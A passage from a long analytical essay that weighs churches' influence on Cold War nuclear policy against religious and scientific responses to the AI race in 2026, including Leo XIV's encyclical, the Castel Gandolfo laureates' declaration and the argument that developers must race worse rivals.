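| Targeting | No intention to kill civilians, and no disproportionate attacks on military targets | Officials wrote that they did not target civilians "as such", but kept the existing targeting policy |
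| First use | An early end to NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first | NATO kept the threat |
| New weapons | A verifiable halt by both superpowers | The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate blocked it |
| The MX missile | No weapons likely to provoke a first strike, which several experts thought included the MX | Congress delayed the missile, then paid for 50 of the 100 that Reagan had requested |
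| Missile defence | Research but no deployment, as they explained in 1988 | Reagan launched a large research programme in March 1983, which never led to the shield he had proposed |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Deep negotiated cuts | The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in late 1983, and the 1987 treaty abolished such missiles on both sides |

William Clark's assurance to the bishops about targeting did not reflect a change in policy. His staff had drafted nearly the same words six months before he sent it, and had given "moral, political, and military reasons" for them, according to papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. President Carter had already shifted the emphasis toward military and political targets in a 1980 directive. The bishops obtained a public statement from the government that its targeting was partly a moral matter, which critics could quote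 back to it.

The freeze campaign also developed independently of the bishops. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, wrote its founding document in April 1980, and voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze that November, just as the bishops were deciding to write a letter. Crisis Magazine's *Media Distortions* counted 155 bishops who had signed Forsberg's proposal, though it pointed out that the second draft of the bishops' letter did not endorse it. Hickey received a request on 5 March 1982 to back the freeze resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield were about to introduce, and he agreed within three days. When he wrote to his parishioners that June, he mentioned his support but deliberately did not argue for the freeze.

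In November 1982, eight of the nine states that voted on a nuclear freeze approved it. Dissent's *The Bishops Stay the Course* described those states as having followed the bishops' advice, because the second draft had come out just before the election. More likely, most voters had already made up their minds, since the freeze campaign had spent months collecting signatures and its proposal had majority support by March.

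The bishops' letter may not explain why the House came to support a nuclear freeze. The House rejected an immediate freeze by two votes in August 1982, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* and the record of the vote. It passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops adopted their letter. But the Democrats had gained 26 seats between the two votes, and the House had been debating the resolution since March. After more than thirty hours of debate, the Freeze Campaign's Washington office told members in a letter, now in the Reagan Library, that they were responding to "overwhelming public support". Maar thinks that politicians used the freeze to win elections and then weakened the resolution. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), written from the campaign's side, acknowledges that the freeze never became national policy.

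The votes on the MX are a better test because they went both ways. In December 1982 Congress refused to pay for the first five missiles. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze movement with stimulating this revolt and wrote that no modern president had lost such a vote before. They also noted that Congress was withholding the money only until the administration found an adequate way to base the missiles. A member who liked the MX could easily have voted for that delay. In late May 1983, after a presidential commission had recommended putting the missiles in existing silos, both houses released money for the programme. The bishops had adopted their letter three weeks earlier, so this was when it should have been most likely to swing a vote on a weapon.

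### Missile defence and the 1987 treaty

The bishops' letter may have had its most direct effect on missile defence, a programme they came to oppose. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy and a devout Catholic, said publicly in 1983 that mutual assured destruction was not a morally sound long-term strategy. Bateman (2019), in *The Vatican's Nuclear Diplomacy from the Cold War to the Present*, reports that the letter raised the same doubt and greatly disturbed the administration. In February 1983 Watkins had urged Reagan and the other military chiefs to look into missile defence. Reagan asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" when he announced the plan on 23 March.

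Reagan had been interested in missile defence for years, so the bishops did not give him the idea. But they had made it harder to defend mutual destruction as a permanent arrangement, and missile defence offered officials a moral answer. Maar argues that it also let the White House take over the freeze campaign's momentum. The episode shows that churches can persuade people that a policy is wrong without having much say in what those people choose instead.

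The administration wanted the Vatican's approval as well. According to Bateman, it sent a team to brief Vatican officials and scientists in January 1986. Several senior clerics told the American ambassador that they could not support a military programme that might take food from the poor. When the Pontifical Academy of Sciences began preparing a report on missile defence in 1985, American officials lobbied the Vatican not to publish it, while the Soviet foreign minister asked John Paul II to criticise the programme publicly. The pope refused the Soviet request and made sure that the report never appeared, which suited the Americans. Both governments evidently thought that his opinion mattered.

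Credit for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is harder to assign. In 1981 Reagan had proposed abolishing these missiles, but many observers thought then that he had chosen terms Moscow would reject. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of Maar's later book, agreed with Maar that the freeze movement significantly affected Reagan's rhetoric and policies. Castelli thought the bishops might have helped bring political leaders back to the negotiating table. Crisis Magazine's *Failed Prophecies* credited Western military policy with making large arms reductions possible and doubted that the bishops' approach would have done as well.

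The treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and was willing to give up more missiles than the Americans did. The churches cannot take credit for his part in it. They did belong to a large public movement that gave Reagan a reason to talk about reductions, and he could not easily reject his own proposal when Gorbachev accepted it. The movement plausibly contributed to the treaty in this way, but nobody can separate the bishops' share from that of the marchers, the physicians or the makers of *The Day After*.

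### The Dutch churches and the cruise missiles

The Netherlands is where churches came closest to changing a government's decision. Catholic and Protestant churches there founded the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV, its Dutch initials) in 1966. In 1977 it began a campaign to rid the world of nuclear weapons, starting with the Netherlands. The campaign gave parishioners a specific demand to make of their own government, and hundreds of local groups took it up.

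In December 1979 NATO decided to place 572 new missiles in western Europe, including 48 cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The Dutch government put off deciding whether to accept them. About 400,000 people marched against the missiles in Amsterdam in 1981, and about 550,000 in The Hague in 1983. An American summary of European polls from August 1983, now in the Reagan Library, found that only a very small share of the public was active against the missiles, but the Dutch were the most active.

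In June 1984 Dutch Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers offered to refuse the cruise missiles if the Soviet Union still had no more than 378 SS-20s, its main weapon of this type, in November 1985. The offer resembled the independent initiatives that the American bishops had recommended. By the deadline NATO counted 441 SS-20s, and Lubbers agreed that the cruise missiles would arrive in 1988, despite a petition with about 3.7 million signatures. The 1987 treaty abolished them before any had arrived.

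IKV wanted the Netherlands to reject nuclear weapons and inspire other countries to follow. It can fairly claim only a share in delaying the Dutch decision on the missiles for almost six years. The missiles stayed out of the Netherlands because of a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and by then the other countries chosen to host them had begun deployment.

Even so, the delay was more than the American churches achieved on any weapon. The Christian Democrats, who led the Dutch government, had formed from a merger of Catholic and Protestant parties and needed churchgoers' votes. Some of their members of parliament also opposed the missiles. A parish group in Utrecht could therefore threaten a governing party with losing votes it needed. American Catholics were split between two parties and could not put the same pressure on Reagan. The Dutch government could also decide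 about the missiles on its own, whereas a freeze needed Moscow's agreement.

### The Holy See and the ban treaty

In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, possessing, using and threatening to use them. The Holy See, the pope's government, is normally a non-voting observer at the United Nations, but it could vote at the treaty conference and voted in favour. It was among the first three states to sign and ratify the treaty when it opened for signature that September.

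The Vatican's vote on the treaty made no difference to the result. Austria, Mexico and several other governments had led the effort, along with a coalition of campaign groups. The Vatican contributed mostly before the vote, when it gave the 2014 conference in Vienna its experts' paper against deterrence. The treaty's preamble acknowledges the work of religious leaders, parliamentarians, academics and survivors of the atomic bombings. Some Catholic-majority countries might have been less willing to support a ban if the pope had still accepted deterrence, though there is no direct evidence of this.

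The treaty came into force in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and no warheads have been dismantled under it. Supporters hope that it will eventually make nuclear weapons as disreputable as poison gas. Bateman doubts that the Vatican can make much progress without American support, and thinks that Francis's condemnation of possession will probably alienate the nuclear powers. He contrasts Francis with John Paul II, whose acceptance of deterrence gave him a greater voice in international affairs. But John Paul II's conditions for accepting deterrence were not met, even with that greater voice, so the Vatican may not have given up much by condemning possession.

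The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty. It was also the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, which it did at its parliament's request. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, formed by a merger of IKV and the Dutch branch of Pax Christi, had helped collect the signatures that led to the parliamentary debate. Forty years after IKV began its campaign, its successor had helped bring the government to the negotiations but had not persuaded it to vote for the treaty.

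### Which kinds of influence worked

Churches were good at getting people to discuss nuclear weapons as a moral question. *Pastoral on War and Peace*, a survey published in *Theological Studies* soon after the 1984 election, noted that bishops' conferences from Japan to Hungary had addressed the subject in 1983. It concluded that the American letter had not transformed electoral politics but had become a major point of reference for debate. Generals and diplomats now had to explain why deterrence was right as well as necessary. In 1982 Edward Rowny, the chief American negotiator on long-range missiles, wrote as a Catholic that deterrence was "the only moral course to follow".

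Churches also gave respectability to views that opponents could otherwise dismiss as naive or pro-Soviet. Jerry Falwell, the fundamentalist preacher, called supporters of the freeze "freezeniks" and "unilateral disarmers". Those labels were harder to apply to 155 Catholic bishops or to Billy Graham, who had been a spiritual adviser to presidents. Churches gave respectability to the other side too. The survey in Theological Studies observed that people had put the French bishops' letter to political use, and it said the Americans were wise not to have written more about the Soviet threat.

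Senior clergy could get hearings that were closed to ordinary campaigners. Time's *Nuclear pacifists question the “just war” theory* reported that scientists sent by the pope met Reagan, Thatcher, Mitterrand and Brezhnev in late 1981 to describe the medical effects of nuclear war. Such access certainly brought the churches' concerns to decision-makers, but there is much less evidence that it changed their decisions.

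Some individuals did act on their consciences. Raymond Hunthausen, the Archbishop of Seattle, withheld half his income tax in protest at military spending and risked prosecution. Watkins used his position to argue for a different strategy. In 1981 Leroy Matthiesen, the Bishop of Amarillo in Texas, asked workers at the nearby Pantex plant, where the United States assembled its nuclear warheads, to consider resigning. Very few resigned. Most would have had to give up a good job in a town with few others, and the plant could have replaced them. In U.S. Catholic's survey of its readers, only 10 percent thought they could launch a nuclear weapon first, even in a war they believed was just, but hardly any of those surveyed would ever face that decision.

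Churches could not deliver votes. "You can't deliver a Catholic vote on anything any more," the psychologist and former priest Eugene Kennedy told Time in 1982. It is also unclear whether the bishops' authority persuaded anyone. Wald cites two studies in which people who knew the bishops had written the message were neither more nor less likely to accept it.

The bishops themselves did not always agree on what to teach. Christianity Today reported that Archbishop Philip Hannan said he would preach against the letter. Twenty-five years later, Catholic Exchange called the letter the peak of a certain kind of activism by bishops, which a new generation did not continue.

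Most Catholics heard very little about the letter in church. By 1987 fewer than a third had heard of it at all. The bishops' national office mainly collected and distributed information, and gave parishes no programme for discussing the letter. In a survey of the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 percent of parishioners had learned of the letter from the pulpit. In 1989 only 28 percent of Catholics said that their priest had spoken about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70 percent had heard him speak about abortion. A great deal of news coverage, with very little preaching, produced the brief shift that Wald measured.

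## What religious leaders now say about the AI race

The American Catholic bishops published their letter on nuclear war 38 years after Hiroshima, while Leo XIV published an encyclical on artificial intelligence three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He compared AI with nuclear technology himself, though the comparison is looser than it sounds. A group of scientists and Nobel laureates who met on Vatican property two months after the encyclical took the comparison furthest.

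### The call to "disarm" AI

Pope Leo XIV took the unusual step of presenting his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in person, on 25 May 2026, alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026) that AI "needs to be disarmed", and that he had chosen a strong word deliberately. He said the church had long worked for nuclear disarmament because it knew that every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. He wanted AI disarmed "in a similar sense", so that it would stop being an instrument of domination, exclusion and death.

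Leo spoke of disarming, but he did not ask for fewer or weaker AI systems. He said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone, and he told his listeners not to fear it. "Disarming, however, is not enough," he added. "We must build." His comparison is therefore about the need for public control of both technologies, and he did not claim that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war. Francis had condemned the mere possession of nuclear weapons, whereas Leo judged AI by its uses and who controls it.

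Pope Leo explained what he meant by "disarming" AI in paragraph 110 of the encyclical, which Cusimano Love quotes. It means freeing AI from "armed" competition, a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets to gain geopolitical or commercial dominance. It also means rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. For example, a company may know best how to build a model that tutors children, but that does not give it the authority to decide what a country's children learn. Leo also wanted to free AI from monopolies and open it to debate so that many cultures could shape it, which he thought regulation alone would not achieve.

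The demand to end monopolies fits the nuclear comparison poorly. Governments have tried to keep nuclear weapons in as few hands as possible, but Leo wants AI to be "welcoming and accessible". A company that lets anyone download its most capable model gives up part of its monopoly, but it also gives the model to people who want to attack a power grid, and it cannot take the model back. A government could instead leave the model with the company and give the public a say in how the company uses it. Leo's wording allows either policy, though the two differ greatly in catastrophic risk.

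His account of the race also focuses on ambition. A post on The Immanent Frame, a blog on religion and public life, takes "disarm" to mean giving up the mentality of domination. But a company that doesn't want to dominate may keep racing because it fears what a less careful rival would do.

### A slower pace, and whose morality

Developers use the term "alignment" for their attempts to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, praises paragraph 107, where Leo wrote that alignment is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. Leo wanted the public to discuss developers' ethical frameworks openly and judge those frameworks by shared standards of social justice. He warned that otherwise those who control AI would impose their own moral vision, which would become "the invisible infrastructure"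 of the systems.

If hundreds of millions of people ask the same model whether to forgive a relative or report a colleague, the developers' views about loyalty could influence more people than any preacher does, and few of those people would notice. Better alignment techniques would not remove this worry, because they would make the model follow its developers' choices more faithfully.

In the same paragraph Leo called for a politics capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities could still take part and ask questions. The AI companies that called for a slowdown in September 2026 wanted to let safety measures catch up. A slowdown meant for safety could end when engineers had solved certain problems, even if they had consulted nobody outside their companies, while one meant for participation could end after a public debate, with the engineering problems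 still unsolved. Leo did not say in that paragraph how long a slowdown should last or what would end it.

In paragraph 98, Leo wrote that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that even the designers understand only to a limited extent how the systems work. This could have been another argument for going slowly, but he asked for deeper scientific research, along with moral and spiritual discernment. Researchers who worry about loss of control start from much the same facts, because a developer who cannot explain a system's decisions cannot be sure how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

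### Limits on AI in war

Leo was more definite about weapons. "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable," he wrote in paragraph 198. In paragraph 200 he set three requirements for military AI, which Cusimano Love describes as non-negotiable:

- A person must be accountable for each decision, and nobody may shift the blame onto "the machine".
- The use of force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".
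- Countries must develop a shared international framework to restrain the race in AI and military technology.

The word "effective" makes the requirement for human control fairly demanding. An officer who has to approve a new target every ten seconds, on a computer's recommendation, only nominally controls the attack. The American bishops also worried about rushed decisions in a nuclear war, and software that speeds up an attack leaves even less time to think.

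These requirements allow many military uses of AI. A navy could use it to find mines, and an air force could use it to warn a crew that a suspected target is a hospital. An armed force can meet the requirements on accountability and control by itself, but an international framework depends on other countries. Until they agree on one, a government that accepts Leo's teaching still has to decide which systems it may deploy.

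### What the encyclical leaves out

In the encyclical, Leo did not discuss human extinction or the possibility of people losing control of a highly capable AI system. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) complains that he never mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most intellectual work) or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists see in it. Levin, in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, was surprised by the same gaps because the Vatican had raised both subjects sixteen months earlier.

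Two Vatican offices addressed existential risk from AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence published in January 2025. *Antiqua et Nova* says that some researchers regard AI as an existential risk that could threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and that this danger demands serious attention. It then repeats the Second Vatican Council's call for an entirely new attitude to war, which comes from the same section of *Gaudium et Spes* as the Council's condemnation of destroying cities. But the note raises extinction while discussing autonomous weapons, not civilian systems that escape their developers' control. It also treats the misuse of AI by malicious people as the more immediate danger.

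Leo neither forbade companies to build more capable systems nor expressly permitted it, and he set no test that a company must pass before it trains its next model. His three requirements in paragraph 200 concern the use of AI in war. A frontier developer could renounce dominance, open its ethical framework to public debate and still train a larger model. In 1983 the American bishops had at least offered criteria by which the public could judge a new missile, though people disagreed about the results.

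One reader commenting on Transformer's article suspected that the head of an AI company would much prefer this encyclical to one that required independent evaluation before every release. Another defended Leo, arguing that nobody knows whether AI progress will level off and that warnings which sound exaggerated could backfire. Leo weakens this defence in paragraph 98, where he writes that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated because the systems are developing so fast. That is a good reason to consider what later systems might do.

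Häggström traces the omission to paragraph 99, where Leo wrote that AI systems merely imitate some functions of human intelligence and do not understand what they produce. People who believe this may find it hard to imagine such a system threatening humanity. This explanation is a guess about Leo's reasoning, and it does not follow from the paragraph that AI cannot threaten humanity. A program can find the weak points in a bank's software without understanding anything in Leo's sense. Leo also granted in the same paragraph that AI often surpasses people in speed and computational capacity.

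Leo talked about extinction that autumn. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, had called for a slowdown, and Gina Christian's *Experts* (2026) reported that two Catholic AI specialists thought the companies' appeals worth heeding. President Trump called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". On 28 September, on the flight home from France, reporters asked Leo what the United States and China should do to prevent a catastrophe. He answered that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that people could not "pretend nothing is going to happen" (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*).

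The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) reports that the Vatican had formed an AI commission, at first to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City. Leo said the Vatican was promoting dialogue and study so that AI would not reach a point "where it could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". He was relatively optimistic about this and told reporters he slept at night.

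Leo's remark on the aeroplane has far less authority than an encyclical, but it makes his silence in May hard to read as a judgment that the danger is imaginary. However, he again proposed more talks among political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations, and did not say what a developer should do if the talks failed.

### The laureates at Castel Gandolfo

In July 2025 Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met in Chicago to discuss how to prevent nuclear war and asked governments to talk more about the military implications of AI. A second assembly, from 14 to 16 July 2026, gave AI and nuclear war equal attention. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the Vatican hosted it in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo and that it was explicitly linked to the encyclical. OSV News' *Nobel laureates call pope’s encyclical a clarion call* lists the University of Chicago's Existential Risk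 Laboratory and the University of Notre Dame among the sponsors.

About 200 people took part in the meeting. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) lists prizewinners in peace, medicine, economics and physics, nuclear weapons researchers, leaders of several faiths, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), by Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that helped arrange the meeting, also mentions AI workers worried about how the technology was developing.

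In its declaration, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the participants wrote that the world was entering "an equally dangerous AI race" while the nuclear arms race was getting worse. They thought humanity had missed its chance to avoid a permanent state of fear when scientists were first developing the atomic bomb, and they did not want it to repeat the mistake. Their main requests about AI were:

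- a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, with verification and with evaluations both inside and outside the companies;
- a ban on fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI without people, unless people can monitor the process and halt it;
- published principles for how AI models should behave, with developers liable if their models do not follow them;
- a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and a rule that no automated system may make the final decision to launch.

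These requests are much more specific than Leo's, and they would limit what companies may build. But the declaration gives little support for the phrase "equally dangerous". Most of the dangers it lists are ways AI could make nuclear war more likely, such as leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, helping attackers damage vital infrastructure, or spreading lies that destroy trust between governments. These are good reasons to keep AI away from launch decisions, but they do not show that the AI race would be as dangerous in a world without nuclear weapons. Only the request about self-improvement deals directly with losing control of AI.

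That request also requires someone to decide whether people really could halt the process, and the participants did not say who. The word "reckless" is also open to dispute, since no government will describe its own command system that way. The participants were stricter about nuclear weapons. They asked governments to negotiate the elimination of these weapons within an agreed and time-bound framework, but proposed no timetable for slowing AI.

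The laureates' declaration is not Catholic teaching, although the Vatican let them use its gardens. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point and said governments would have to turn its principles into rules. Thirteen days after the assembly, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace it.

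A different group, the World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, met in Rome from 2 to 4 December 2026. Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* reports that Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, spoke beforehand of nuclear weapons, climate change and AI as three existential threats. He cited experts who put the risk of AI destroying humanity as high as 20 percent. Leo received the participants on 2 December and encouraged them to help AI become "an instrument of peace". In their final declaration, they asked for a binding international treaty to regulate AI and a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Zazoom's *Summit Nobel per la Pace appello finale* (2026). The July assembly had requested a treaty covering only nuclear command and launch systems.

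### Other churches and religions

In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published an evangelical statement of principles on AI. The signers expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but wrote that they did not fear the future because they trusted God. They defended military AI within the limits of just war because it might save lives and better protect civilians. They wanted human oversight of any lethal action and held people fully responsible for what their systems did.

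The American Catholic bishops' worry about accurate nuclear missiles also applies to military AI, because a military might attack more often with an AI system that kills fewer bystanders in each attack.

Some evangelicals wanted to limit the technology itself. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two American pastors, wrote to Trump in favour of AI tools that cure diseases. They opposed building autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knows how to control. They gave developers a clearer rule than Leo did a year later, but no denomination had voted on it.

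In Britain, Wilson (2026) focused in *Premier Christianity* on the encyclical's question of whether AI was advancing at the expense of human dignity. That September, the columnist Chris Goswami argued in the same magazine that the church must take warnings about AI seriously without forgetting Christian hope.

Jewish and Muslim leaders joined a Vatican initiative, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, at a ceremony in January 2023. Leaders from other religions signed it in July 2024 in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose because of the bomb. The signers promise to support principles such as accountability, impartiality and privacy. A company could follow all of these without slowing its race against rivals. The corporate signers that Cusimano Love names are Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Salesforce. They do not include any of the three developers whose leaders signed the 2023 warning about extinction.

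### The industry's answer

Some people in Silicon Valley responded to the encyclical by saying the pope should not comment on matters outside his expertise. Cusimano Love answers that Leo trained as a mathematician and leads a church with more than 1,400 universities. She adds that some priests are scientists or engineers who advise governments on AI, and that the Vatican has brought clergy and AI executives together for over a decade in meetings called the Minerva Dialogues.

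A pope can get good technical advice. The American bishops had it in 1983 too, but some of them still could not explain the weapons they had opposed. Pope Leo was more careful, telling his audience in May, "We do not possess technical answers." That made him harder to embarrass, but it also left engineers with few recommendations they could test or carry out.

Cusimano Love's better argument is that the church does not sell AI. AI companies profit if the public believes that their products are safe and that the industry can regulate itself. Independence does not give a church technical knowledge, but it is a reason to listen when the church asks how much evidence a company should have before putting other people at risk.

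Others in the industry welcomed the pope's interest. Olah regularly consults Catholic thinkers about the ethics of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with Leo that people in his position should not decide the future of AI on their own. A company can agree with this and keep making those decisions, much as Reagan's officials claimed to agree with the bishops but kept their nuclear policy. But Anthropic later joined the calls for a slowdown, whereas the Reagan administration fought the nuclear freeze.

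Häggström also thinks it very likely that AI wrote large parts of the encyclical. He cites analyses by Daniel Filan and by a writer called Linch, who considered Claude the most likely assistant. If the analyses are right, Leo's warning about a few companies' invisible moral influence may have been written partly by one company's product. That would not weaken his arguments, but readers could reasonably want to know about it.

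Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, attacked AI regulation on religious grounds. Cusimano Love reports that he gave lectures near the Vatican claiming that people who propose AI regulations are the Antichrist, and she suspects that he was trolling Leo. Thiel had explained the idea more carefully in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He said the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk and offering regulation as the answer.

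Even someone who does not believe the prophecy has serious reason to worry that frightened people might accept a world government they could never remove, and an agency able to inspect every large data centre would be powerful. But Thiel argues as if an inspector who tests a model before its release were a tyrant. His argument would also count against the 1987 missile treaty, which let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile bases without creating a world government. Leo also fears concentrated power, but in the encyclical he was writing about companies that already have a great deal of it.

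## Whether fear of a worse rival justifies building dangerous AI

Many leaders of frontier AI companies now say they would rather go more slowly. They keep building partly because they fear what a less careful rival would do, much as Christian defenders of deterrence feared the Soviet Union.

### The case for getting there first

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of the argument by a frontier developer. The company wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave reliably well, and that competition could push companies or nations into deploying untrustworthy ones. It meant to build such systems anyway because it thought safety researchers needed them, since the worst problems might appear only in systems nearly as capable as people and some safety methods worked only on large models. In another description of itself, reposted by forum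 user kouteiheika, Anthropic called this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company reasoned, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others.

The bet depends on three beliefs:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whatever this company does.
2. Whoever is at the front will largely determine how dangerous it is.
3. This company will be more careful than the others.

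Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now also stresses the rival's politics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he agreed with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expected projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies were preventing. He thought that even if those projects avoided an accident, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

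The worse rival is sometimes another American company and sometimes China. Congress could require every American company to take the same care, and a careful company would then have much less need to beat the others, but Congress cannot require this of a company in Beijing. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason for Anthropic to race OpenAI, unless their competition keeps both of them ahead of China.

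Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, has heard this argument in informal conversations with people at Anthropic. In *The AI arms race* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down loses to a less scrupulous one. He writes that their sleepless nights showed on their faces, and that he found no arrogance in them, only "something closer to vertigo". Camosy thinks no company can escape this problem alone and only an international agreement can relieve the pressure.

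Camosy sympathizes with the people he spoke to and does not name them. His account is good evidence that their fear is sincere, but not that they are right about their rivals. They also have other reasons to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. People in that position may find it hard to tell, even privately, how much of their belief that the world needs them at the frontier comes from fear and how much from ambition.

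### What the three nuclear positions imply

Anscombe held that a government that disarms and is then conquered has not committed its conquerors' crimes. By the same reasoning, a company that refuses to build a dangerous system is not guilty of a catastrophe that a rival later causes. That removes some of the pressure to take part but does not show that taking part is wrong. Grisez condemned deterrence because it required an intention to kill innocent people, which AI developers do not have.

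Amodei's argument is closest to Novak's, who thought that a government with a duty to protect its people may not leave them at the mercy of a tyranny. But Novak was writing about officials and allowed private citizens to accept injustice without resisting. Anthropic is a private company with no electoral mandate to defend anyone. Novak also thought that a government needed sufficient arms but not necessarily superior ones, whereas Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to "an army of medieval swordsmen" facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, matching a rival may not be safe for long, so he argues for more than Novak thought necessary.

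The American bishops accepted deterrence only as a step toward disarmament, and since September 2026 Amodei has similarly wanted to keep building while pressing for a slower pace. But the case for tolerating deterrence applied to the arsenal a country already had, and training a more capable model is more like deploying a new missile. A company that declined to train one would lose many customers and much investment, but it would not expose itself to attack.

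The mutual fear in the nuclear debate recurs in arguments about AI. Derrick observed that Moscow could use Novak's argument to defend its own deterrent. In Catholic Futurist's *Can the Pope stop the AI arms race?*, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says that people answer his warnings with "if we don't do it, China will". A Chinese engineer with doubts about the race could read Amodei's essays on keeping the American lead and decide that stopping was impossible. But Jones also thinks American national security specialists increasingly see losing control of AI as plausible and harmful to their own country, and he supposes that people in China are having a similar conversation.

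With both nuclear weapons and AI, restraint also seems to reward the reckless. Harold Brown made that complaint about the Soviet Union. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Amodei, predicts that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI. There is less evidence for this than there is about missiles, because no country has yet stopped AI development and watched what its rivals did.

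Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but almost everyone else carried on. Anyone who builds something dangerous because they fear a rival ought to keep checking how serious the threat is, and be prepared to stop if it turns out to be small.

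### Where the comparison breaks down

The owner of a nuclear deterrent hopes never to fire it, and the massacre it threatens happens only if deterrence fails. Deterrence has other dangers even while it works, such as a false alarm. By contrast, a company that tries to build AI more capable than people creates the danger by succeeding, and it wants as many people as possible to use its model. The company may still succeed in building something safe.

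Another difference is that a more capable model gives a rival a reason to hurry, whereas a missile that can survive an attack gives it a reason not to attack. Finishing first therefore protects people only if the winner can use its lead to restrain the others or to defend against what they build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because a defender can use a model to find and repair weak points before an attacker does. It is less plausible for biological weapons, where Amodei wrote that attackers have a strong advantage.

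The argument from wrongful intention mostly does not apply to AI developers, because they do not intend a catastrophe, though it would apply to a government that built AI to attack cities. For other developers, the doctrine of double effect still requires that the risk be proportionate to the expected good, and the ordinary rule against recklessness requires precautions. John-Clark Levin, who leads research at Kurzweil Technologies, gave Catholic Futurist the example of laboratories that make viruses deadlier to study them. Some scientists defend this work because it may help them make vaccines, but he said even they would call it grossly immoral to do it on an open bench without gloves or a mask, because that would endanger billions of people.

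Fear of a worse rival can count in favour of building AI, as part of the good that the builder hopes to do, but it cannot replace precautions. Similarly, a sloppy laboratory across town might be a reason to run a careful one, if the careful one was likely to produce a vaccine before the other had an accident, but it would not excuse working without gloves.

Levin also argued that no single government has the moral standing to decide for eight billion people which risks are reasonable. A patient may accept an operation with a 10 percent chance of death, but the surgeon may not impose that chance on the patient's neighbours. A strict rule of consent would forbid airliners, because they occasionally crash onto people on the ground who never agreed to the risk. People put up with that risk because it is tiny, their governments regulate it, and most of them benefit from flying. Some developers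 think the risk from AI is far larger, and a farmer in Kenya has no vote on American or Chinese policy. Neutral countries had the same complaint about nuclear deterrence.

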